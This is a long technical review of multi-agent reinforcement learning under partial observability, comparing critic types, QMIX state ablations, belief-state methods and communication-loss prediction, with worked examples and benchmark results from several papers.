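A critic that receives the agent's history can distinguish these two situations, but one that receives only the state cannot, because the coin is the same before and after the look. When trained on one-step errors, the state-only critic learns a value of 4.5 for both heads and tails. The table gives the average temporal-difference error, $r+V(\text{next})-V(\text{now})$, for each action before the agent has looked.

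| Action | History critic | State critic |
|---|---|---|
| look | −1 + 10 − 4.5 = 4.5 | −1 + 4.5 − 4.5 = −1 |
| wait | 0 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |
| guess | 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 | 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 |

The state critic gives waiting a score 1 higher than looking. More training cannot change this because both actions leave the coin as it is, so the critic's estimate cancels out of the comparison, whatever its value. An agent that starts with equal probabilities will therefore learn to wait more and look less.

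Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, attribute the problem to the fact that a return depends on both the state, which determines what the environment does next, and the agent's history, which determines what the agent does next. They also observed the effect in networks trained on Heaven-Hell, a task in which an agent at a fork must turn left or right to reach heaven, and only a visit to a priest elsewhere on the map reveals the correct direction. The critic that received only the state gave an agent at the fork the same value whether or not it had visited the priest. A critic that received both history and state gave a higher value after the visit.

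### The bias enters through bootstrapping

The one-step error uses $V(\text{next})$ in place of all the rewards that have not yet arrived. This substitution, called bootstrapping, is where the state critic goes wrong. If the program instead uses the full return and subtracts $V(\text{now})$, it gets the same scores as the history critic: $9-4.5=4.5$ for a look followed by a correct guess, 0 on average for waiting, and −4.5 for guessing.

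Subtracting a state value is harmless because the agent chooses its action without seeing the state. Once the history $h$ is fixed, the subtracted term contributes on average

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,V(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)=V(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)=0,$$

since the probabilities always sum to 1. A critic used only as such a baseline can be wrong about everything and still leave the expected gradient correct.

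MAPPO lies between these extremes, because generalised advantage estimation adds up one-step errors with weights that fall by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step. In the coin game without discounting, looking scores $-1+5.5\lambda$, where 5.5 is the error at the correct guess. With $\lambda=0.95$, looking scores 4.2 and waiting about −0.1, so the bias hardly matters. It can matter when the information becomes useful much later. With $\gamma=0.99$ as well, an error of 5.5 that came 28 or more steps after looking would no longer outweigh the penalty for looking.

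### Four kinds of critic

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to teams. It compares the policy gradients that four kinds of critic produce, assuming that each has learned its values exactly.

| Critic | Input | Expected gradient | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| local history | one agent's history | correct | lowest |
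| central history | all agents' histories | correct | equal or higher than local history |
| state | the true state | possibly biased | if unbiased, equal or higher than central history |
| history-state | all histories and the state | correct | equal or higher than central history |

The local and central history critics give the same expected gradient because their values are related by

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb E\big[Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

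A local critic learns by averaging over what teammates may have seen and done. A central critic estimates a separate value for each case, but the policy update still averages over these cases because the agent's policy cannot depend on which one holds.

A central critic therefore gives agents no extra help in coordinating, at least in expectation. Lyu and colleagues tested this on the Climb Game, where the best joint action earns 11 but an agent that attempts it alone can leave the team with -30. Their central critic took the joint action as input, so it could store the whole payoff table. Over 50 runs, agents settled on a joint action worth 5 whether their critics were central or decentralized. A single controller choosing for both agents found the joint action worth 11.

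The proof that state critics can be biased uses two joint histories that imply the same probabilities for the state but lead the agents to act differently. The expected returns then differ between the two histories, but the average state value is the same. The tiger problem gives a numerical example. In the version Lyu and colleagues use, opening a door ends the episode. Both agents listen twice, then open the door opposite the noise, or a random door if they heard one noise on each side.

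This policy earns an average of −16.175 per episode, made up of −4 for two rounds of listening and −12.175 for opening the doors. A state critic values the first round of listening at −18.175. The tiger's position does not show how many times the agents have already listened, and one in three steps across episodes is a door-opening. The critic's estimate therefore assumes a one-in-three chance that the next step is the last, so it includes three expected rounds of listening instead of two.

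The error is much larger once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. Another round of listening, followed by opening the right-hand door, is then worth about 17.9, but the state critic's figure is still −18.175. (Lyu and colleagues print 19.93, which leaves out the cost of the extra listening.)

Their introduction calls the possible bias "unbounded", but the theorem shows only that the two gradients may differ. The coin game supports "unbounded" in one sense. If a guess wins or loses $M$ instead of 10, the state critic undervalues looking by $(M+1)/2$, which grows without limit as $M$ increases. But the bias is bounded within any single task that has bounded rewards and discounting.

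### When more information means noisier updates

Giving a critic more information can increase the variance of updates, contrary to the common intuition that it makes them steadier. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the teammate picks its drink at random, a local critic always assigns cereal a value of 1.5, while a central critic assigns it 3 or 0, depending on the drink. The average is the same, but the central critic gives the agent that picks cereal a fluctuating signal about a choice it made without knowing the drink.

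Teammates' observations have the same effect. In the Guess Game, each of two agents sees a random bit and must name the bit that the other saw. The team earns 10 if both are right, loses 10 if both are wrong and gets 0 otherwise. The agents cannot learn to beat chance, and a local critic correctly values every action at 0. A central critic receives both bits, so its values vary between 10, 0 and −10 depending on which guesses are right, with a variance of 50. The agents still did no better than chance in any of 40 runs.

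These results do not establish that MAPPO's updates are noisier than IPPO's. The theorems concern updates that multiply exact action values into the gradient, whereas MAPPO uses sampled rewards and subtracts a baseline. A better-informed baseline can remove noise. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face weak or strong enemies and cannot tell which, and the return is 10 against weak enemies and 0 against strong ones, whatever the agent does. A local critic predicts 5, so every advantage computed from full returns is +5 or −5. A critic that sees the enemies' strength predicts the return exactly, so every advantage is 0.

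Assuming that the critic's values are exact is also a strong assumption. Lyu and colleagues note that the local history critic, which has the best theoretical properties, is usually the hardest to learn, because it must infer from one agent's observations what a central critic receives directly. State values are often the easiest to learn. In practice, choosing a critic means trading off errors in the critic against variance in the gradient.

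### What the experiments found

Lyu and colleagues compared the critics on a wide range of tasks, with 20 runs per method. They found no significant difference on most tasks.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Go Together, Merge, Small Box Pushing, SMAC | local and central history critics usually performed the same |
| Antipodal, Cross, Find Treasure (navigation) | the local critic was reliable; some runs with a central history critic struggled to reach the best solution |
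| Capture Target | similar on small grids; the central history critic fell behind as the grid grew from 6×6 to 12×12 |
| Cleaner (two agents cover a maze) | with a central history critic, both agents took the longer path instead of splitting up |
| Tiger problem | the local critic did better; with a central history critic, the agents stopped listening and opened an agreed door at once |
| Move Box (10 for a near target, 100 for a far one) | both history critics led to the near target, the state critic to the far one |
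| Recycling (large items need two agents) | no critic taught the agents to collect large items |
| Predator and Prey | the history-state critic was ahead, mainly late in training |
| SMAC, using COMA | the state critic was best in most scenarios |

COMA, in the last row, is an older policy-gradient method that compares the team's value with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently.

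Two of these results can be explained. In the tiger problem, opening an agreed door without listening earns −15 on average, slightly more than the listen-twice policy described above, so agents that cannot yet coordinate have a reason to stop listening. In Move Box, the near target is a suboptimal choice that agents tend to settle on, as in the Climb Game, and the state critic's bias happened to push them away from it. The theory gives no reason to expect that such bias will usually help.

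The state critic's success on SMAC doesn't contradict the theorems either. Lyu and colleagues argue that distant units there seldom affect what an agent should do, so histories that share a state have nearly the same value. The state is also a compact input, while a history contains much redundant information.

The results were different when Baisero and Amato trained single agents on eight tasks designed around gathering and remembering information, again with 20 runs per method. The state critic kept up on only one task, Car-Flag. It failed completely on four, reached a mediocre policy on two, and collapsed partway through training on the last. The history-state critic matched or beat both other critics on all eight, and only agents trained with it learned to solve the two Heaven-Hell tasks. These experiments used one-step errors, which expose the bias fully. Estimates with a $\lambda$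 of 0.95 should be less affected by it.

It is less obvious why the state helps a critic that already has the history, since the policy gradient needs only history values. Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state works as a ready-made feature, because a network has to learn from scratch how to summarise a long history, while the true state is a random draw from the belief that the history implies. If they are right, any other state drawn from the same belief would work as well, but they did not test this.

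Based on their results, Lyu and colleagues recommend using the history-state critic by default for an unfamiliar task, and local critics when no simulator is available.

### Which kind of critic MAPPO has

Lyu and colleagues list MAPPO among the methods with history-state values. Whether that is right depends on what the critic receives as input and whether it has memory.

| Configuration | What the critic can use | Closest kind |
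|---|---|---|
| IPPO, recurrent | the agent's own past and present observations | local history |
| MAPPO, recurrent, concatenated observations | everyone's past and present observations | central history |
| MAPPO, recurrent, agent-specific state | past and present states and own observations | history-state |
| MAPPO, feed-forward, agent-specific state | current state and own current observation | state |

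For SMAC, Yu and colleagues recommend a recurrent critic with agent-specific input. This differs slightly from the theorem's critic, which receives every agent's history, but the same argument applies. It requires that, for agent $i$'s update, the critic's values averaged over all information missing from $i$'s history equal the value of that history. Any exact critic that retains all of $i$'s history meets this requirement, whatever other information it receives. In practice, a recurrent critic retains only what it has learned to encode in its memory vector, so it can lose information that the policy retains.

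A recurrent critic that receives only the environment state differs from the pure state critic in the theorems because it can remember past states. SMAC's observations are determined by the state, so a critic with a good memory of past states could work out what every agent has seen.

The risk of bias in the bottom row depends on the policy. On 6h_vs_8z and corridor, Yu and colleagues used policies without memory. If each agent acts only on its current observation, and the state determines that observation, then the state also determines the whole team's behaviour, and an exact state critic is unbiased. State-critic bias therefore cannot explain a failure on these two maps with these policies. The risk is greater when a feed-forward critic is paired with a recurrent policy.

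### One ranking for every state that looks the same

In QMIX, only the mixer sees the state, so each agent has one ranking of its actions for all the states that share its history. By monotonicity, the individually best actions form the best joint action under the team value in every state:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a}Q_{tot}(\mathbf h,s,\mathbf a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(h_1,a_1),\dots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

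A team under partial observability needs the joint action that is best on average over the states that fit its joint history, which is the one that maximises $\mathbb E_{s\mid\mathbf h}[Q_{tot}(\mathbf h,s,\mathbf a)]$. If the value function is unrestricted, this action can be very different from the best action in any one of those states. In the coin game, guessing heads is best in one state and guessing tails is best in the other, but looking is best on average.

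Marchesini and colleagues prove that in QMIX, the joint action with the highest team value in any given state also has the highest average value across states. This is because the same joint action is best in every state, so it has the highest average however the states are weighted, including by the agents' belief. Information about the state therefore cannot leak into the agents' choices. They give a similar proof for QPLEX.

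The proof covers only the choice of action for given utilities, but access to the state can also change which utilities QMIX learns. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B and cannot tell two states apart. A gives a reward of 1 in state 1, which has a probability of 0.8, and a reward of -3 in state 2. B always gives 0. A's average reward is 0.2, so the agent should choose A. The table shows the best fits for a flexible monotonic mixer that receives the state, with both actions equally frequent.

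| | Values of A and B in state 1 | Values of A and B in state 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 1 and 0 | −3 and 0 | |
| Best fit that ranks A first | 1 and 0 | −1.5 and −1.5 | 0.45 |
| Best fit that ranks B first | 0.5 and 0.5 | −3 and 0 | 0.20 |

The better fit ranks B first because squared error gives more weight to the rare but large loss. A mixer that ignored the state could fit only the averages, 0.2 and 0, and would rank A first. So using the state does not make the agents' choices inconsistent with the learned team value, but it can make that value a worse guide. This constructed case does not show that the effect is common on benchmarks.

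The proof does not cover Weighted QMIX, because its second, unrestricted network can rank joint actions differently in each state, and that network's values enter the training targets. The optimistic weights add a separate distortion. In the coin game, with $\alpha=0.1$, they count a lucky blind guess ten times as heavily as an unlucky one. If the mixer's input omits the coin, the value of guessing settles at 8.2 instead of 0, so guessing seems nearly as good as looking first.

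### Replacing the state with noise or zeros

If the state cannot inform the agents' choices directly, it may matter less than its role in QMIX suggests. Marchesini and colleagues tested this on SMACLite, a version of SMAC that runs without the StarCraft II engine. They replaced the mixer's state input either with random numbers between 0 and 1 or with zeros, which give the mixer the same weights in every situation. Scores are average returns from 0 to 20, where 20 means winning every battle.

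| QMIX mixer input | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 7sz | 5s10z | 5s10z, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state | 16.0 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| noise | 12.4 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| zeros | 11.4 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 14.7 |

With the settings chosen for the state version, QMIX scored 3.6 to 7.8 points lower when the state was replaced with noise or zeros. Marchesini and colleagues then re-tuned the versions without the state on 5s10z, which closed most of the gap. Those versions scored 14.5 and 14.7, compared with 15.8 with the state. Marchesini and colleagues describe the replacements as comparable or superior to the state. QMIX's results were at best comparable, and only on this map. The superior results came from QPLEX, which scored 18.0 with noise and 18.3 with zeros, compared with 16.2 with the state.

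Rashid and colleagues had concluded the opposite from their own ablation, that QMIX needs the state to perform consistently across tasks. Their reduced version, which did very poorly on 3s5z, removed the state from the mixing weights but kept it in the final bias, so it removed less state information than replacing the state with zeros did.

The experiments used different simulators, maps and scores, so their results don't directly contradict each other. In both, removing the state from a working QMIX hurt performance. Re-tuning showed that part of this loss can come from keeping settings that suit only the original version. An ablation without re-tuning attributes that part to the missing state. Marchesini and colleagues re-tuned on only one map, so it is unclear how much of the loss elsewhere comes from removing the state.

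### When the critic costs more than the missing information

An agent with partial observations can perform poorly either because no policy available to it is good or because training fails to find a good one. Benchmarks seldom separate these causes because the best policy is unknown. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) separates them exactly for one small control problem.

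A single agent observes a number $v$ and pushes it towards zero, while a second number that it never observes keeps disturbing $v$. The penalty grows with $v^2$ and with the square of the agent's push. The agent has no memory and applies a push of $-kv$, so it only has to learn the gain $k$. The critic takes only $v$ as input and fits a quadratic function, which has the same form as the true values.

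| Controller | Gain $k$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| best controller with memory | – | 0.1989 |
| best controller without memory | 1.65 | 0.2196 |
| where one-step actor-critic learning comes to rest | 24.79 | 0.2964 |

The best memoryless policy performs 10.4 per cent worse than the best policy with memory. The learned policy is 35 per cent worse than the best memoryless one, so learning accounts for nearly four fifths of the total shortfall.

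This happens because the critic has no term for the hidden number, which keeps restoring the fluctuations in $v$ that the agent removes, so that large values of $v$ persist. The critic instead accounts for this persistence through the curvature of its value function, which it estimates at 16.7 when the true figure is 1.11. It therefore greatly overestimates how bad large values of $v$ are, and the agent learns to push much too hard.

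A critic with the full state removes the bias in this problem, whereas in the coin game the full state caused it. The difference is due to the agent's memory. Here the agent acts on $v$ alone, which is part of the state, so the state determines what both the environment and the agent will do. In the coin game, the agent's behaviour also depends on whether it has looked, which the state does not include. A critic that bootstraps needs enough information to predict both the environment and the agent.

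Bootstrapping less also helps, as it did with the coin. In Gözel's problem, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.95 changes the final cost very little, but between 0.98 and 0.99 the excess over the best memoryless policy falls from roughly a quarter to about 1.5 per cent. This drop comes when the learner looks ahead about two to three times as long as the hidden influence persists, so no single value of $\lambda$ is safe for every problem.

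Gözel then trained neural networks with PPO for ten million steps, with five runs per setting. At $\lambda=0.9$, the median cost was 0.3175 for agents that saw only the current $v$ and 0.3165 for agents that saw the last 32 values. At $\lambda=0.99$, the costs were 0.2338 and 0.2265. The extra observations made little difference, although they covered enough of the past to estimate the hidden number. An earlier implementation with shorter training had shown a benefit from them. Gözel did not test recurrent networks.

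The mechanism could affect teams, because teammates' histories are part of what is hidden from each agent and their influence persists over many steps. The closest match is IPPO with a feed-forward critic, which receives only one agent's current observation. A MAPPO critic that receives the state lacks different information, and QMIX has no critic. The percentages do not apply to teams, because they come from one linear system with a fixed environment, whereas teammates change as they learn. The same check can still be used on a team trained with PPO, by raising $\lambda$ while keeping the observations the same. If the team improves, missing information cannot fully explain its earlier failure.

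## What memory can recover and what only a teammate knows

"Partial observability" is a common explanation for a low score, but it covers three different problems. The team may need information that no agent has. One agent may have the information, but not the agent that must act on it. Or the agents may have enough information, but training fails to teach them to use it. More memory, more communication and better training each help with only some of these problems, so the right remedy depends on which one the team has.

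### Four returns and three gaps

Four expected returns separate the losses:

- $J_{\text{state}}$ is the return of the best single controller that sees the true state and chooses the joint action.
- $J_{\text{pool}}$ is the return of the best single controller that receives every agent's history, but not the state.
- $J_{\text{dec}}$ is the return of the best team whose members each act on their own history.
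- $J_{\text{train}}$ is the return of the team that training actually produced.

No return in this list can exceed the one above it. The sensing gap, $J_{\text{state}}-J_{\text{pool}}$, is the return lost because no agent has some of the information. The sharing gap, $J_{\text{pool}}-J_{\text{dec}}$, is the return lost because agents do not share the information they have. The learning gap, $J_{\text{dec}}-J_{\text{train}}$, is the rest of the shortfall.

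Oliehoek and colleagues proved the corresponding inequalities for optimal Q-values. They showed that the values for a team whose members share everything one step late lie between those of the pooled and decentralised cases, and that each further step of delay can lower the value but never raise it.

An example shows how the gaps differ. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the team earns 1 if agent 2 names the side that came up. In the first version, nobody sees the coin. In the second, only agent 1 sees it and cannot signal. In the third, agent 1 can step into agent 2's view before the toss, which reduces the team's reward by 0.1, and then raise its left hand for heads or its right for tails after the toss. The last row of the table adds the tiger problem with two steps.

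| Task | $J_{\text{state}}$ | $J_{\text{pool}}$ | $J_{\text{dec}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that nobody sees | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin that only agent 1 sees, no signal possible | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin that only agent 1 sees, signal costs 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tiger problem, two steps | 40 | 10.8 | −4 |

(The timing of the move matters. If agent 1 could wait until it had seen the coin, it would move only for heads, and its absence would mean tails. The average cost would then be 0.05 and the best return 0.95.)

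In the tiger problem, a controller that knows where the tiger is earns 20 at each step. A controller that receives what both agents hear listens once. With probability 0.745, both agents hear the tiger behind the same door, and opening the other door together then earns 17.9 on average. If they hear it behind different doors, the controller listens again. Two separate agents never know whether they heard the same thing, so the best they can do in two steps is to listen twice and lose 4.

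A team that never learns to signal earns 0.5 in all three versions of the coin game. In the first version, only a new sensor would help, and in the second, only a communication channel would. In the third, the team could earn 0.9 with the observations and actions it already has, so 0.4 of its shortfall is a learning gap.

### Why teams fail to learn signals

Signalling is hard to learn because it helps only when agent 1 signals consistently and agent 2 uses the signal. As long as agent 2 ignores the raised hand, stepping into view lowers the reward by 0.1 with no benefit. Signalling makes up for that loss once agent 2 names the right side 60 per cent of the time, but agent 2 gains nothing by responding while agent 1 raises its hands at random. This is another case of relative overgeneralisation, in which the agents miss a good convention rather than a good joint action.

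*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) reports results on SpeakerListener, an MPE task in which one agent knows which landmark is the target but can only send signals, and the other can move but does not know the target. With each agent limited to its own observations, QMIX averaged −24.9 and MAPPO −59.6. QMIX's return is a lower bound on $J_{\text{dec}}$ because a decentralised team achieved it, so MAPPO's learning gap was at least 34.7. Missing information cannot explain this gap, because both teams had the same observations. The result comes from one implementation with three training runs, and other settings might close the gap.

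Some ways of computing values also discourage signalling. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that values computed as if agents pooled their histories are too low for actions that inform a teammate, since a pooled controller already has the information. In the third coin game, such values are 0.9 for stepping into view and 1 for staying away. A team that chose its first move by these values would stay away and then earn 0.5. MAPPO's critic and QMIX's team value avoid this error because they are meant to estimate what agents earn when they act on their own histories. Methods that train a policy on the full state or on everyone's observations, and then replace the missing input with a guess, still make it.

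### A memory vector in place of a belief

Both baselines usually use a recurrent network to summarise an agent's history in a memory vector. Ideally, this memory retains the information needed for later decisions, according to *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025).

An agent sometimes needs to remember very little. In the tiger problem, as long as both agents only listen, each needs just two numbers: how many more noises it has heard on the left than on the right, and how many times it has listened. The first determines the odds of "tiger left", which are $(0.85/0.15)^d$ for a difference of $d$. Together, the two numbers determine how likely each of the teammate's possible histories is.

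MAPPO trains the actor's memory only to improve the clipped objective, and QMIX trains its memory to reduce the error in the team value. Neither method trains memory to estimate the state. An observation that becomes useful much later has only a weak effect on either objective, so the network may never learn to store it.

Even perfect memory can reduce the sharing gap only through what an agent observes of its teammates. In the second version of the game, no network can recover the coin from agent 2's history, because that history contains no information about it. In the third version, a network can recover the coin once agent 1 signals it. Passing information through ordinary actions like this is called implicit communication.

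### How recurrent memory breaks in training

MAPPO's ten-step chunks cut off the gradient, and they also start from stored memory vectors that go out of date once the first gradient step changes the actor that produced them. With ten epochs and an unsplit batch, only the first of the ten updates starts its chunks from vectors that the current network would produce. In the other nine, the probability ratios compare the old policy with a new network that starts from an old network's memory. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) addresses this in single-agent PPO by recomputing the memory vectors and the advantages before each epoch, which requires an extra pass through the whole batch.

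The problem of outdated memory vectors can be much worse in Q-learning, because a replay buffer holds experience from many updates ago. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied it for single agents in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, calling it representational drift and recurrent state staleness. One solution is to replay every episode from its first step, which rebuilds the memory exactly but is slow for long episodes. Another is to store the vectors and accept that they become outdated. A third, called burn-in, runs the network over some earlier steps to warm up its memory and trains it only on the steps that follow. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) notes that burn-in uses a lot of computation on observations the network isn't trained on. According to *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019),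 stored vectors reduced the Q-value errors caused by outdated memory more than burn-in did, and Kapturowski and colleagues proposed combining the two. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) adopts the combination with a longer burn-in and shorter training sequences.

Stale memory vectors may explain the failures of QMIX versions that train on short sequences, but not those of Rashid and colleagues' version, because it replays whole episodes.

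Teammates whose behaviour changes cause trouble even when the vectors are exact, because the meaning of an observation depends on that behaviour. Suppose that agent 1 in the coin game raises its hands at random for a long time and then begins to signal reliably. QMIX's buffer of 5,000 episodes still contains mostly random signals. If every episode contains a signal, after 1,000 new episodes a raised left hand goes with heads in only 60 per cent of the stored cases, just enough for signalling to break even. Feeding the current joint action into the team value does not correct this, because it does not update the meaning of an earlier action. MAPPO adapts to a new convention sooner because it discards its data after each batch.

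### Hiding enemies from most of the team

SMACv2 includes an optional test, the extended partial observability challenge, that deliberately widens the sharing gap by creating what Ellis and colleagues call meaningful partial observability. Partial observability is meaningful in their sense if one agent observes something that matters to another agent's choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observation.

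1. The first agent to see an enemy continues to see it normally whenever it is in range. If several agents see it first at the same step, a random draw picks one of them.
2. At that moment the program makes one random draw for each of the other agents. With probability $p$, the agent will be able to see this enemy whenever it comes into range.
3. If the draw fails, the enemy stays invisible to that agent for the rest of the episode, even at close range.

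Ellis and colleagues recommend $p=0$, where only one agent can ever see each enemy. They had to make two more changes before $p$ made much difference. SMAC normally gives agents a list of the actions open to them, which includes an attack only if the enemy is within shooting range, so an agent could detect a hidden enemy from the list. The challenge removes the list and treats an impossible action as doing nothing. It also pits six agents against five enemies, because with equal teams the agents struggled so much with basic fighting that choosing targets together hardly mattered.

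QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving the task in several cases at $p=1$, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates at $p=0$ and did about as badly at $p=0.5$. Ellis and colleagues attribute the $p=0.5$ result to the difficulty of choosing targets as a group, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. On average, 3.5 of the six agents can see a given enemy at $p=0.5$, but the probability that all six can is only about 3 per cent.

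The drop from $p=1$ to $p=0$ is clear evidence that hiding enemies from teammates hurts both baselines, but we can't tell how much of the loss better training could recover, because nobody knows the best decentralised return at $p=0$. Agents might in principle learn to signal a target's position by the way they move, and Ellis and colleagues hope the challenge will encourage algorithms that do so. Some of the loss may also come from the sensing gap, since if the only agent that can see an enemy dies, no living agent can see it. Ellis and colleagues also say that at $p=0$ only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If that is meant literally, the team also loses firepower, which no communication could restore.

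QMIX generally had a smaller gap between $p=0$ and $p=1$ than MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues suggest that QMIX is "perhaps better able to use the global state" to deal with the hidden information. Their caution is justified because the two methods used different codebases, and Ellis and colleagues did not apply the changes to observations and state that Yu and colleagues recommend. MAPPO's critic therefore lacked the agent-specific input that had worked much better than the plain environment state on SMAC's harder maps, and a weaker critic could produce the same pattern. Rerunning the challenge with the agent-specific critic would test whether MAPPO's gap shrinks.

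### Learning beliefs about the state

If reward alone trains memory poorly, a separate network can learn to estimate the state from an agent's history. In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Pritz and Leung (2025) first record the true states while agents act at random. They use these data to train a network that maps a history to a probability distribution over states. The agents then learn independently without access to the state, each using its observation and a summary of this distribution.

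They tested the method on four grid tasks with three runs each.

| Task | What is hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | which of three treasures is real, until an agent visits an oracle that reveals it for one step | better final return, faster learning |
| Gathering | parts of the grid that no agent currently sees | better final return, slower learning |
| Escape Room | parts of the grid not yet explored | better final return, faster learning |
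| HoneyComb | the two best reward fields, known to only two of ten agents | poor, as were both baselines |

The method succeeded on tasks where teammates had little or no information that an agent lacked. In Oracle all agents receive the same observation, and in Gathering the observation combines everything the agents see. HoneyComb is the only task where some agents have information that the others lack. The uninformed agents would have to infer the best fields from the movements of the informed ones, but the belief network was trained on random movements, which carry no such information. Retraining it on data from partly trained teams might help if the informed agents had begun to lead the others.

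These results do not show how learned beliefs compare with QMIX or MAPPO, because the baselines were recurrent versions of two independent Q-learning methods. The belief network also had access to true states during pre-training and the baselines never did, so part of the gain may come from the additional data.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a similar idea directly with MAPPO in *GlobeDiff*. They argue that a network trained to predict one state averages distinct possibilities. If a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two corners, the average lies between them, where there is no treasure. GlobeDiff uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible state remains. Repeated runs can give different states for the same observations.

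Cutting the agents' sight range in SMACv2 from 9 to 3 lowered MAPPO's win rate by only 0.03, so Yang and colleagues made the battles harder by removing enemy types and hit points from all observations. This change mainly widens the sensing gap, whereas Ellis and colleagues' challenge widens the sharing gap. The table gives some of the win rates, in per cent, over three runs.

| Map | GlobeDiff's input | MAPPO | MAPPO with larger networks | GlobeDiff |
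|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | own recent observations | 27 | 1 | 49 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | own recent observations | 20 | 1 | 28 |
| 6h_vs_8z | own recent observations | 12 | 1 | 47 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | all agents' observations | 21 | 24 | 38 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | all agents' observations | 13 | 15 | 25 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | all agents' observations | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The first three rows are more informative because each agent there estimates the state from only its own current observation and the three before it. A decentralised team can therefore win at least 47 per cent of the battles on 6h_vs_8z. MAPPO wins 12 per cent, which is a learning gap of at least 35 points. In the SMACv2 battles, GlobeDiff's agents exchange observations at every step and MAPPO's do not, so its gain comes from both communication and better inference. Yang and colleagues also gave MAPPO's agents the joint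 observations as input, and on some maps they did worse than with their own observations alone. More information cannot lower the best achievable return, so the larger input must have made learning harder on those maps.

The larger MAPPO networks had about as many parameters as GlobeDiff, and Yang and colleagues conclude that capacity alone is not enough. This is reasonable for the SMACv2 maps, but the fall from 27 to 1 per cent on MMM2 suggests that the large network failed to train at all. The listed settings include 15 epochs per batch, which Yu and colleagues had found harmful on that map. GlobeDiff also starts with a model trained on a previously collected dataset.

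Its policies learn from the true state and receive the estimate only when they act. This may do little harm in battles, but training gives such a policy no reason to gather information. In the game with the coin under a cup, it would learn to guess immediately, because the true state always contains the answer. Acting on a sampled state, it would then earn 0 on average, instead of the 9 available to an agent that looks first.

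### Predicting what teammates observe

Santos and colleagues' method, MARO, estimates the teammates' observations instead of the state. It assumes that agents send each other their observations over an unreliable channel, where each message arrives with a probability $p$ that the agents do not know in advance. At $p=0$ execution is decentralised, and at $p=1$ every agent has the joint observation.

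During training, the policies or utility networks receive the joint observation. A recurrent network learns alongside them to predict how every agent's observation will change in the next step. During execution, each agent runs its own copy of this predictor. Observations that arrive go directly into the agent's input, and the predictor fills in the missing ones, using its earlier predictions if several messages in a row fail.

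Santos and colleagues designed tasks in which agents need each other's observations. In HearSee, one agent knows where the landmark is but not its own position, while the other sees both agents' positions but not the landmark. In SpreadXY, some agents see only horizontal positions and others only vertical ones. In SpreadBlindfold, three agents must cover three landmarks without seeing each other. The table shows average returns (higher is better) when $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents in the middle column trained with randomly dropped messages and received zeros and a flag for each missing observation.

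| Task | Method | Own observations only | Messages, gaps filled with zeros | Messages, gaps filled by MARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | QMIX | −62.2 | −29.1 | −28.8 |
| | MAPPO | −70.5 | −30.9 | −31.4 |
| SpreadXY, 4 agents | QMIX | −1,132.6 | −1,014.0 | −850.0 |
| | MAPPO | −1,116.9 | −1,149.7 | −827.4 |
| SpreadBlindfold | QMIX | −416.1 | −398.3 | −382.3 |
| | MAPPO | −420.3 | −412.5 | −399.9 |
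| Foraging | QMIX | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| | MAPPO | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Comparing the first and last columns overstates the benefit of prediction, because only the agents in the last column receive messages. In HearSee, the messages account for nearly all of the improvement. In SpreadXY, messages add about 119 points with QMIX and prediction adds another 164, but with MAPPO the messages did not help without the predictor.

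Across four algorithms and six tasks, MARO equalled or beat every alternative in 22 of 24 combinations. The exceptions were QMIX and independent Q-learning in the foraging task, where agents collect food together. QMIX did better there without messages than with MARO. Its utility network never had to rely on predictions during training, and when Santos and colleagues dropped messages in training too, QMIX's score rose from 0.44 to 0.60. The same change worsened results in some other settings.

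Even the tests at $p=0$ do not measure pure decentralised execution, because Santos and colleagues assume that every message arrives at the first step. In HearSee the landmark does not move, so one message at the start is enough if the predictor remembers it. The same assumption would remove the sharing gap from the second version of the coin game.

MARO's predictor gives all training data equal weight, including steps where agents explored at random or followed habits they later dropped. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, multiply each step's prediction error by

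$$\tilde w_t=\max(0,\,1+\lambda \hat A_t),$$

rescaled so that the average weight is 1. Here $\hat A_t$ is the advantage from an IPPO or MAPPO critic, and $\lambda$ is a tuning parameter unrelated to the one in advantage estimation. With $\lambda=0.5$, a step with an advantage of 1 counts three times as much as one with an advantage of −1, and steps at −2 or below do not count at all.

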